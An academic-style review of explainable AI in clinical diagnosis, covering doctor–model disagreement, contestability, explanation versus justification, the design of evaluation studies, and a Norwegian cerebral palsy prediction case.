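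An AI system's output will stay the same whatever reasons the doctor gives for disagreeing. If she could adjust the system's settings, she might keep adjusting them until it agreed with her. She can only choose between its judgement and her own, so the disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side", as Kempt and Nagel put it. They compare this to a case where a colleague gives a dissenting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They don't think the doctor in charge should simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

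When an AI system contradicts a doctor's diagnosis, their "rule of disagreement" requires her to ask a colleague for a second opinion, rather than giving her an explanation. If the system agrees with her, she needn't do anything more. Hospitals would need far fewer second opinions this way, and a human being would remain responsible for every diagnosis. But the colleague can't see the model's reasons any better than she can. In the case of the overlooked disease, he might well overlook it too, and the two doctors would then overrule a model that was right.

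Lim and colleagues would rather get the reasons from the model, and they quote Kempt and Nagel as saying that an interpretable system allows a doctor to interpret its inner workings as reasons. They leave out the first half of that sentence, where Kempt and Nagel write that such a system "is not providing reasons". Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor has to bring her own assumptions to what she sees, like the radiologist who takes a bright patch on a heat map to be the shadow that worries her. They think an interpretable model can give her additional evidence but can't act as an independent check on her diagnosis. They also doubt that explanation methods will ever be good enough to replace a colleague, since the models find correlations, not causes.

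Jongsma and Sand raise a different objection to the rule in *Agree to disagree*. They argue that the burden of proof is symmetrical, whereas the rule requires further justification only when doctor and machine disagree. Agreement can also mislead. If the doctor and the system have both missed the same tumour, the rule lets her close the case.

The rule also depends on the doctor making up her mind first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, expect that some doctors will be tempted to consult the system first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest preventing this with software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already entered, or by appealing to professional ethics. The same temptation is a problem for critical engagement, because a doctor who reads the model's reasons before forming her own view has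 nothing to compare them with. Lim and colleagues specify in two of their three cases that the doctor has made her judgement before she consults the model.

### When a disagreement is meaningful

A conflict between a doctor and an AI system can come from a mistake by the doctor, a malfunction of the system or a difference of opinion. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, illustrate this with three patients whom a doctor assesses for breast cancer with the help of AI. In the first case, the doctor mistakenly plans a first treatment after copying the patient's history wrongly, while the system correctly refers to earlier treatments. In the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting last-stage cancer in a patient who feels perfectly well. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the system finds an early one, and neither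 has made an obvious error.

Kempt and colleagues call a disagreement like this last one meaningful only if the doctor can understand how the system reached its diagnosis, because otherwise there is nothing to debate. They compare an opaque system to a parrot, which nobody can properly disagree with because it repeats sentences it has learned without representing what they mean.

All three conflicts look the same at first, because the doctor has one diagnosis and the screen shows another. Explanations could help her tell them apart, which is a good practical argument for them, though Kempt and colleagues don't quite make it. If the display showed that the system had taken an earlier treatment into account, she would check the file and find her own mistake. If it showed a strong signal where the image contained only an artefact, she would suspect a malfunction. She could then save the harder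 thinking for cases where she and the system really disagree.

Kempt and colleagues insist that the doctor have the last word, because the system can't take responsibility for anything. They call this her "prerogative to be wrong". But she also has a duty to give reasons when she rejects a reasonable suggestion, as she would with a colleague's, even if she is willing to take the blame. They worry that a doctor who always has to defend herself against an unexplained output may stop proposing riskier diagnoses, such as those of comparatively rare diseases, and that her overall precision may get worse.

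### What it takes to contest a diagnosis

Patients may want to disagree too. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that an AI diagnosis is explainable in the relevant sense if the patient can effectively contest it. (This is Søren Holm, not the Holm who defends the Explanation View.) A right to say "I disagree" does little for a patient who doesn't know what there is to disagree with. Ploug and Holm think patients need four kinds of information, which break down into 13 items.

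| What the patient contests | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Use of her data | The types of data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | The data the system learned from, who labelled them, and how the system was tested for bias |
| Performance | How well the system performs, and which tests showed it; the key inputs behind her diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision |
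| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is legally responsible |

*Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, a 2022 chapter, raises the number to 14. Ploug and Holm don't expect most patients to ask for any of this, but the hospital must always tell the patient that it used AI advice and have the rest ready.

A clinician who wants to contest an output needs much of the same information, but the performance row matters most to her. The doctor treating the 74-year-old man on the surgical ward would want to know that his sepsis alert rests on lactate and blood pressure, what else could explain those readings, and which new result would bring the risk below the threshold. She would also want to know how often the system is wrong about men his age.

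Ploug and Holm say that their requirements don't make any type of AI less accurate, because nobody has to follow the whole calculation. That is true of most of the requirements, but if the model is a black box, a post hoc method has to identify the key inputs behind a diagnosis, which raises the problem of fidelity again.

In a later paper, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current explanation methods leave many of a patient's reasonable questions unanswered. A patient may ask why she has this disease and not the one her neighbour has, when their symptoms are the same. A doctor can usually answer, because doctors compare alternatives when they make a diagnosis. Most AI systems classify the data without explicitly making such comparisons. Ploug and Holm add that most explanations describe how a system works in general and not why it produced a particular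 output. This is too sweeping, since feature attributions are often about a single patient. But an attribution for a sepsis prediction still doesn't explain why the diagnosis is sepsis and not a blood clot in the lung.

### Doctor and system as parties to an argument

That missing comparison is central to *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024), which approaches the problem through argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should. The field classifies dialogues by their goals. In an explanatory dialogue, one party passes on their understanding of something to the other. In a critical discussion, the parties test a disputed claim by challenging and defending it. The paper argues that a doctor's exchange with a diagnostic system is typically closer to a critical discussion, even though explainable AI sounds like a case of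 explanatory dialogue.

In one example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The system diagnoses an anaemia in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, together with a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it isn't acute leukaemia, which could also cause these symptoms. A good answer would be that the anaemia explains everything, while leukaemia doesn't explain two of the blood results: the absence of immature cells and the presence of a certain antibody.

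The doctor in this exchange wants a justification for the diagnosis. Understanding, as many philosophers define it, would also require her to infer the right answer in similar cases, for instance if the patient were a man or had once been addicted to drugs. She may need some of that ability to judge the evidence, but her aim is the right diagnosis for this woman. For that reason, Bodlović and colleagues conclude that inquiry, a joint search for the truth, is a better model of what doctor and system should be doing than even critical discussion.

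The imagined system is far more capable than a feature attribution, which could list how much each blood result contributed to the score but couldn't provide an argument that leukaemia fails to explain those results. That argument is about blood and disease, not the model, and would be just as good if the model had reached its diagnosis in a completely different way. If this is what doctors need, perhaps they should ask for good arguments and disregard fidelity to the model.

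### Explanation or justification

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, distinguish an explanation, which shows how a system actually reached a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision is correct. The two can also differ when people make decisions. Lim and colleagues describe someone who reports a colleague for stealing office supplies out of dislike for him. The dislike explains the report, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justification does more than transparency for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions. Savulescu also co-wrote the paper on critical engagement, which defends transparency, though only as one valuable thing among others.

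An earlier article by Muralidharan and others, which Lim and colleagues discuss, shows why someone might give up on transparency. A patient called Hal learns that an AI system has recommended palliative care for him instead of chemotherapy, and that it gave a lot of weight to the fact that he likes badminton. The explanation is faithful, but it doesn't help Hal decide, because he can't tell whether badminton stands for something that matters or reflects a bias in the data.

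Lim and colleagues reply that the doctor could take badminton as a sign of an active life and use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. That might well be a good conversation, but she would be supplying the medical meaning herself, which is close to the gap-filling they warned against with the black box. Her guess also doesn't clearly support the recommendation, since an active patient might be expected to tolerate chemotherapy better. The reply still works because she can check her guess by asking Hal, and can discount the recommendation if the guess is wrong.

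Lim and colleagues also consider a model that relies on the patient's yoghurt consumption, the number of plants in the hospital and the climate where the patient grew up. No amount of training would help a doctor make sense of such a model. They argue that it is too early to assume that good models must be like this, and cite an interpretable score for emergency patients that predicts very well.

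The alternative is to leave the model opaque and add a second system to justify its outputs. In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu describe a black box that makes the decision and a second algorithm that then writes a medical justification for it. Similar software already exists for identifying birds in pictures. A sound justification could give a doctor plenty to engage with, and Lim and colleagues agree that it sometimes would.

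They object that people are bad at telling sound justifications from subtly flawed ones, especially under stress. They ask the reader to imagine a doctor who employs a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. He can make a convincing case for almost anything, so his defence of a decision is no evidence that it is right. Patients will either realise this and ignore him or be misled. A language model that writes a justification for every output of a black box would have the same problem, and it would become more dangerous as it got better at arguing.

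This is a good objection to systems that defend whatever they are given. A faithful explanation is different because its content depends on what the model did. For example, the heat map highlighted the name of the hospital, whereas the rhetorician would have talked about the tumour.

Lim and colleagues then suppose that someone has built an honest justifier, which reasons well and points out when the black box has probably made a mistake. They concede that this would be very valuable, but still object that nobody would know whether its reasoning is good at making new predictions, whereas a transparent and accurate model reveals reasoning with a proven record.

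That reply is weaker because the model's record supports its whole calculation, not the few factors a doctor sees on the screen, unless the model is simple enough to show in full. Reasoning that predicts very well can also be a bad guide to treatment. A doctor who learned from the pneumonia model that asthma is protective would hold a false and dangerous belief. An honest justifier with some knowledge of medicine might have caught the error.

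Doctors could use both a faithful explanation, which shows what the model relied on, and an independent argument, which shows whether those are good grounds for treating this patient in this way. A doctor needs the argument about leukaemia to assess the case of the woman with dark urine. To decide how much support the model's prediction adds to that argument, the doctor also needs to know whether the model used the blood results.

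### When there is no time to deliberate

Critical engagement takes time, and Lim and colleagues accept that in an emergency the delay may do more harm than good. They cite a study of children whose hearts stopped outside hospital, in which each additional minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to discharge by 12%. The study measured ambulance delays rather than time spent thinking, but it shows how harmful a few minutes of reflection could be. The rule of disagreement has the same weakness, because finding a second doctor also takes time.

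Emergency staff differ in how much they want to know about how an AI system reaches a diagnosis. In an interview study that Lim and colleagues cite, some staff wanted to see why a system had made a diagnosis so that they could decide whether to investigate further. Emergency clinicians in another study raised fewer concerns about transparency.

Engaging with an explanation can be quick. A doctor who sees low blood pressure at the top of the model's list of reasons, and knows that the patient has just had an epidural, can draw the conclusion in a few seconds. A team that has to act immediately can still read the model's reasons the next day and learn something for future patients, which is the benefit Lim and colleagues care about in the case of the nurse.

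### What the argument assumes about people

Much of this argument rests on claims about how clinicians behave, which an invented case cannot establish. The most important claim is that seeing a model's reasons makes people less likely to accept its wrong advice, a mistake known as over-reliance. Lim and colleagues expect opaque systems to cause over-reliance in some doctors, who always defer to an accurate model, and under-reliance in others, who reject correct advice. Showing doctors the model's reasons is supposed to help both groups.

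They cite two 2023 studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance. They add that the findings depended on the type of explanation and the domain, so the studies don't establish that explanations would reduce over-reliance for a doctor looking at a sepsis alert. For under-reliance, they cite three 2003 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people quickly came to distrust an automated aid after it made errors they couldn't explain. The experiments are evidence of a problem with opaque aids, but a list of contributing factors might not solve it, since the list might not explain the error either.

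The argument also assumes that clinicians can understand the reasons they are shown. In one trial, explanations didn't help clinicians cope with a biased model. Like the researchers who ran it, Lim and colleagues conclude that designers should involve clinicians and that clinicians need to know more about AI. They want explanations in plain language, perhaps written by a language model that describes how the main model works. This would make the explanations easier to read, but the language model could introduce further inaccuracies about how the main model works.

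Two further assumptions are that practising on a model's reasons keeps clinicians' skills sharp, and that more skilful clinicians rely on models more appropriately. Both are plausible, but clinicians who are given a list of reasons every day might instead get worse at finding reasons themselves. Researchers would have to follow clinicians for months or years to find out which happens. The claim about wrong advice is easier to test, because an experimenter can give some clinicians only the advice and others the same advice with its reasons, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

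## How studies test whether an explanation did its job

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who see a prediction with clinicians who see the same prediction and its explanation. If they only compare explained predictions with no AI, the prediction might account for the whole benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time unaided, then 87.7% with an AI prediction, and then 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map.

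Of the six-point rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, the bare prediction accounts for 5.2 points and the heat map for 0.8. The heat map's share comes to about seven readings out of 875 and wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Someone who compared only 82.5% with 88.5% could easily credit explained AI with the whole gain. Ud Din and colleagues separate the two steps when they discuss this study in detail, but elsewhere they cite the full rise as one of 23 positive results for explanations.

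What "prediction alone" includes also matters, because some studies show a confidence score next to the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pools 33 experiments and counts predictions with and without a confidence score as AI without explanation. In one of these experiments, people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made them more accurate, but the confidence scores helped them judge how far to trust each prediction. London, who wants doctors to rely on a model's tested record, could fairly ask studies to compare explanations with confidence scores. Space on a hospital's screen is limited, so an explanation should be more useful than whatever else could be shown there.

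Researchers can assign each display to a different group or show all of them to the same people in turn. The second design needs fewer clinicians, who are hard to recruit, and compares each one's results across displays. But the neurosurgeons saw the heat maps last, after reading every scan twice, so even a large gain might have come from practice. Haag leaves out studies that showed the same people several displays, because what they learn from one can affect how they use the next.

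### Planted errors

An explanation meant to help clinicians disagree with a model for good reasons has to be tested on wrong advice, which a good model rarely gives. If the model is right 90% of the time and a clinician judges 20 cases, she will see about two errors. Researchers therefore add errors, either by choosing cases the model got wrong or by altering its advice, and don't tell participants which cases these are.

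Studies should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. In several of the imaging studies with mixed results, explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. Haag describes an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between displays, but people accepted wrong advice less often when the explanation also showed evidence against the model's answer.

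Few clinical studies make this check. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and both used displays designed for that purpose: one gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Two found harm, one found no effect, and in the last, explanations made clinicians more confident in right and wrong predictions alike. (A separate experiment with 92 radiologists, which the review left out because people had designed the explanations by hand, also found that heat maps didn't reduce over-reliance.)

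In one of the studies classed as harmful, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. That is worrying, but it is evidence against explanations only if clinicians follow the AI less often when they see its predictions without explanations.

Planting errors in the AI's advice also makes an experiment less like ordinary work. If a third of the advice is wrong, participants may become suspicious of all of it, whereas a doctor who has used a reliable model for a year may have stopped checking. Planted errors that are crude are easier to catch than the ones a real model makes. Such an experiment can show whether clinicians can use an explanation to catch a mistake, but it is a poor measure of how often they would do so on a busy ward.

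### Judging before or after seeing the advice

In some experiments, the clinician sees the advice from the start and gives one answer. In others, she records an answer before seeing the advice and can then change it. Researchers learn much more from the second design. If a doctor who saw the advice from the start gives the right diagnosis, they can't tell whether she would have reached it anyway. If her first answer was wrong and she switched to the right one after seeing the advice, the advice probably helped.

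But asking a clinician for a first answer also changes how she works. Kempt and Nagel proposed software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, so that she can't just work backwards from the system's answer. An experiment that records first answers has the same safeguard, so it may overestimate how well an explanation would work on a ward where the score appears as soon as a nurse opens the chart. It could also underestimate this, since people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

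### Vignettes, patients and tests without people

Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide about written or imaged cases instead of patients in their care. Every participant can judge the same cases, the researchers know the right answers, and planted errors can't hurt anyone. But participants can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, as a doctor might when an explanation makes her doubt a prediction.

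Observing real care avoids this problem but creates others. Deliberately giving doctors wrong advice about real patients would be unethical, and researchers may never learn the right answer. If the 74-year-old man on the surgical ward gets antibiotics because of his alert and never develops sepsis, they may not be able to tell whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked.

Of the 51 imaging studies, only four took place in clinical practice or something close to it. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for covid. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnosis at three centres. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or lost their own skills, and almost none measured what happened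 to patients.

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a widely used classification of such tests in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). It has three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, such as doctors | The real task, such as making a diagnosis |
| Human-grounded | People who may have no expertise | A simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation |
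| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Nothing; researchers measure a formal property, such as the size of a decision tree |

The name of the last level, "functionally grounded" evaluation, is confusing because it doesn't involve any users, while the functional account judges an explanation by what it does for a user. Tests of fidelity and stability belong to this level, including the one in which Brankovic and colleagues counted how often explanations of the same prediction agreed. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests were most appropriate after experiments with people had shown that the kind of model or explanation was useful.

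Simplified tasks can also mislead, because someone who can predict exactly what a model will say may still not notice when it is wrong. Haag excludes experiments that asked people only to predict the model's output. On the functional account, an explanation meant for a doctor ultimately needs an application-grounded test, which is still uncommon. Ud Din and colleagues rejected 90 articles after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In 21 of the 51 studies they kept, specialists inspected the explanations or clinicians filled in questionnaires about them, but nobody measured whether diagnoses changed.

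### When disagreement pays

Whether a doctor should ever overrule a model that is more accurate than she is depends on how well she chooses when to do it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. There are two possible answers, such as sepsis or no sepsis, and their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. For every 100 patients:

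| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

Assume that she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. She then gets 72 patients right and 2 wrong whatever the explanation shows, and it can only make a difference to the 26 patients on whom they disagree. Let *a* be the share of right advice that she accepts in these disagreements, and *r* the share of wrong advice that she rejects. Her accuracy is then:

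accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18*a* + 0.08*r*

If she always defers to the model, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, which gives 0.90. If she always ignores it, *a* is 0 and *r* is 1, which gives 0.80. To do better than constant deference she needs 0.72 + 0.18*a* + 0.08*r* to exceed 0.90, which simplifies to:

*r* > 2.25(1 − *a*)

When the doctor and the model disagree, the model is right 18 times for every 8 times the doctor is. So for each percentage point of right advice she rejects, she has to reject an extra 2.25 points (18 divided by 8) of wrong advice to make up for it.

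Suppose an explanation helps her accept 90% of the right advice and reject half of the wrong advice. Her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.162 + 0.04, or 92.2%, which is better than she or the model could do alone. If she still rejects half of the wrong advice but accepts only 70% of the right advice, her accuracy falls to 88.6%, and she would have done better to follow the model every time. At that rate of acceptance, she would have to reject more than 67.5% of the wrong advice to be more accurate than the model. If she accepts less than about 56% of the right advice, she can't be more accurate than the model even if she rejects all of the wrong advice.

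If an explanation is equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong, the doctor accepts the same share of both, so *r* equals 1 − *a* and the formula gives her an accuracy of 0.80 + 0.10*a*. This can never exceed the 90% she would get by deferring, but it rises as she accepts more advice. If a persuasive explanation raises her acceptance of all advice from 70% to 90%, her accuracy rises from 87% to 89%. A study that measured only accuracy would report that the explanation had helped, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad.

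Doctors and models often make the same errors, because a blurred scan or an unusual patient is hard for both. Suppose the doctor and the model are as accurate as before but make the same mistake on 6 patients in 100 instead of 2. They now disagree on only 18 patients, and the model is right about 14 of them. Accuracy becomes 0.76 + 0.14*a* + 0.04*r*, so she needs *r* to exceed 3.5(1 − *a*) to beat the model's 90%. The doctor who accepts 90% of right advice and rejects half of the wrong advice now scores 90.6%, barely better than if she always followed the model. If she shares all 10 of the model's errors, she can't beat it, because she never disagrees with it when it is wrong.

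If the doctor and the model never make the same mistake, the formula is 0.70 + 0.20*a* + 0.10*r*, and the same doctor is right 93% of the time. An explanation that helps doctors disagree with the model is therefore most useful when the model makes mistakes that doctors wouldn't.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. A doctor might reasonably accept lower accuracy in return for fewer missed cases. The calculation also leaves out any effect an explanation might have when doctor and model agree. An explanation could expose one of the 2 shared errors by showing that the model relied on a bad blood sample, or it could make both errors look correct.

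Researchers can estimate *a* and *r* if they record the clinician's first answer and include enough wrong advice. When the first answer differs from the AI's advice, 1 − *r* is the share of wrong advice the clinician accepts (over-reliance), and 1 − *a* is the share of correct advice the clinician rejects (under-reliance). An explanation improves appropriate reliance if it raises *a* or *r* without lowering the other.

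### Why acceptance and trust are poor outcomes

Many studies instead measure whether clinicians accept the advice, trust it or like the explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about vignettes before and after seeing a system's advice. Some saw only the result, some saw it with a SHAP attribution, and some received an explanation in clinical terms. The clinical explanation increased acceptance the most. Clinicians who accepted the advice more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, and to find the system more usable.

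This is useful to a designer who already knows that the advice is good and wants doctors to follow it. But an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong. The doctor who was right 92.2% of the time accepts about 78% of the advice she initially disagrees with. Another doctor who accepted the same share with no idea which advice was right would be right only 87.8% of the time, and might well report more trust. The correlation between trust and acceptance doesn't help, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could raise both.

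Clinicians' ratings don't reliably show whether an explanation did its job. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 imaging studies that explicitly measured it, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of the 22 that measured usefulness. But explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions in only two of the six that measured protection. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding aren't reliable either. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs.

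The interviews in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest why people might like an explanation that teaches them little. The cardiovascular professionals interviewed strongly favoured SHAP, often because it agreed with their experience. One was pleased that the top factor was what they "would have guessed at first glance". Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", although most found the display intuitive after a brief explanation. Clinicians who like an explanation because it confirms what they expected may like it just as much when both they and the model are wrong.

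These ratings also often come from very few people. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper rightly warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

### A false explanation as a control

Even when decisions improve, the explanation's content may not be the reason. Clinicians might take more care when there is more to read, or follow advice more readily when it looks well supported. Drug trials address a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. Studies of explanations can do the same by showing some clinicians an explanation that looks genuine but has meaningless content.

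*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its explanations show how much each factor raised or lowered the dose. Eight clinicians, half with no more than three years' experience, chose doses for 40 cases without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that the cases were the same. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel.

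| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Dose only | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

In the study by He and colleagues, the bare AI recommendation reduced the average dosing error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. Neither step was significant on its own, though the two together were. The researchers emphasise that doses improved significantly with explained AI but not with the bare recommendation, and suggest that doctors may be unwilling to take advice from a black box. The results don't support this very well, since the two reductions were almost equal. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The more experienced clinicians became more confident although their accuracy hardly changed.

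For the false explanations, the researchers took 10 cases and randomly shuffled which factor went with which effect. A high glucose reading might then appear to have lowered the dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made sense by accident. The clinicians again saw the model's dose, now with a shuffled explanation, and nobody told them that anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and the junior clinicians were especially likely to do worse.

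Scrambling the explanations made a difference, which suggests that the clinicians were reading them and that the content mattered, not just the presence of a plausible-looking list. Comparing predictions with and without explanations can't show this. But the study was very small, with eight clinicians and 10 cases, and its benefit score combines accuracy with confidence. A doctor who sees nonsensical reasons for a dose should become less confident in it, so part of the measured harm may have been good judgement.

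A fuller version of the experiment would pair each kind of advice, right and wrong, with each kind of explanation, genuine and scrambled. Clinicians who reason well from explanations should reject wrong advice most often when its explanation is genuine, because only a genuine explanation can reveal what the model got wrong. If clinicians reject it just as often when the explanation is scrambled, they are probably catching errors in some other way.

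He and colleagues fitted each genuine explanation to the model's behaviour but penalised it for contradicting medical knowledge, so even these explanations didn't simply describe the model. One patient had received less insulin before lunch, and his glucose had gone up afterwards. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose, although the model hadn't changed.

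With the penalties in place, the explanation's top ten factors included 80.6% of the factors that experts had picked as most important, up from 58.6%. This shows that the explanations agreed more with the experts, but not that they became more faithful to the model. If the odd result came from the approximation, the new explanation is an improvement, but if the model did respond that way, the new explanation hides a fault that a doctor needs to know about. The scrambled control doesn't test faithfulness either, because it compares medically sensible explanations with nonsense, and an explanation can be medically sensible without describing the model.

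### What the pooled results show

Haag's meta-analysis combines experiments on two-option decisions. It measures effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores vary. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, a moderate effect. Compared with AI without explanations, the improvement was only 0.09, based on about 7,700 participants. If accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, explanations would have added less than one point.

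Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting, such as unclear methods for assigning people to groups, distorted the result. In studies at low risk, explanations improved performance by 0.05 compared with AI alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The improvement was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

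Only three of the 33 studies, from two of the 27 reports, involved clinical tasks. Two were about diagnosing neurological disorders and one was about choosing an insulin dose. The other studies used tasks such as spotting poisonous mushrooms, judging loan applicants and picking out rotten strawberries. Only one of the clinical studies, a neurology study, is described as having medical participants. Explanations didn't consistently improve accuracy in the neurology studies. In the insulin study they made no significant difference to accuracy, but people relied more on the AI's answer when it came with an explanation.

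Doctors might benefit more than Haag's average suggests, because they know enough medicine to notice when a model's reasons are odd, as they did when the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. Or they might benefit less, because explanations often repeat what they already know. The meta-analysis can't settle this, and because it pools overall accuracy, it also can't show whether a small average gain combines better use of correct advice with worse handling of wrong advice.

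The imaging review is closer to clinical practice, but its studies are weaker. Of its 51 studies, 33 included 10 or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues automatically rated a study as high risk if it had fewer than 10 clinicians and required at least 20 for a low-risk rating, though they call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. They rated only eight studies as low risk. Some of those eight, such as a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps, provide little evidence about decisions.

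Three of the eight studies address most directly whether explanations improve diagnosis, and none found that they did. One is the study of emergency physicians who didn't change their diagnoses. Another tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer and found that adding more detail to the explanation made them less accurate than they were with the simplest AI display. The third is the neurosurgeon study, in which the heat maps changed some minds, but 31% of those changes were for the worse.

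Most of this evidence concerns heat maps and other attributions. Ud Din and colleagues think similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations in terms of clinical concepts are more promising. Haag finds no significant difference between types of explanation, though few of the pooled studies are clinical. In the imaging review's strongest study in favour of counterfactuals, the 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactuals more than heat maps, but they weren't experts. Evidence that other displays help clinicians resist wrong advice comes mainly from the two studies that showed opposing evidence or similar past cases. These had 10 and 16 participants, and accuracy in the larger one rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

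## Infant cerebral palsy: explanations for comparing two judgements

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, studied clinicians who, unlike participants in a vignette study, had to examine real patients and answer for their decisions. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team developing a model to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain.

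Babies enter the hospital's screening programme because of complications during pregnancy or birth. The checks can continue until they are six, although nine in ten of these children don't have cerebral palsy. The disorder has no known biological marker, so specialists watch how a baby moves. They usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is between one and two. One specialist described relying on a "gut feeling" that comes from observing the child. An earlier answer would spare most parents a long wait, and treatment is more effective if clinicians recognise the disorder before six months, while the brain is still very adaptable.

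The model estimates a baby's risk, from 0 to 100%, from a three-minute video that parents can record on a phone. Researchers developed it from 557 videos collected over 17 years. The model is too complex for a person to follow directly, and the team's attempts to explain it post hoc hadn't satisfied the clinicians.

### A score with nothing else

The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. When the developers asked them, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted, even when shown mock-ups. They knew little about AI and were thinking about real patients.

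The developers later realised that they themselves had wanted technical explanations. They felt responsible for the predictions and wanted to know which patterns the model had found. That is a good reason for an engineer, but clinicians have other purposes. Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar difference when they reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it.

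The Norwegian team showed clinicians the bare score to see what they would ask. The head of the clinic allowed a test on ten infants, and the team recruited nine. Three clinicians took part, and they saw each prediction only after deciding on the child's further treatment.

For infant 1, the model predicted a 1% risk. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, and they shrugged.

Infant 2 also scored 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, had already decided to call the child back in three months as a precaution. The model's apparent certainty troubled her, and she asked to see what in the video had led to its prediction, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

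### The replayed clip

The team observed the clinicians for three days to learn how they reached their own judgements. During that time, one clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video of a baby and two didn't. She went back to that point in the video and played about ten seconds. Her colleagues looked doubtful. She played it again, pointing at the screen, and after the third replay both said they could see the signs too. They agreed to schedule a follow-up, although nobody had described what they saw.

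This gave the developers the idea of using the model to pick out a clip as well. By the time infant 3 came in, they had made a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video, so that clinicians could find the high-scoring stretches and watch them again.

Hanne and two colleagues were confident that infant 3 had no signs of cerebral palsy. The model's overall prediction of 8% was close enough to their judgement, but Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1%. The graph showed that the risk rose above the 35% cut-off only in windows near the end. The clinicians watched the last 30 seconds again and noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot. They explained that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

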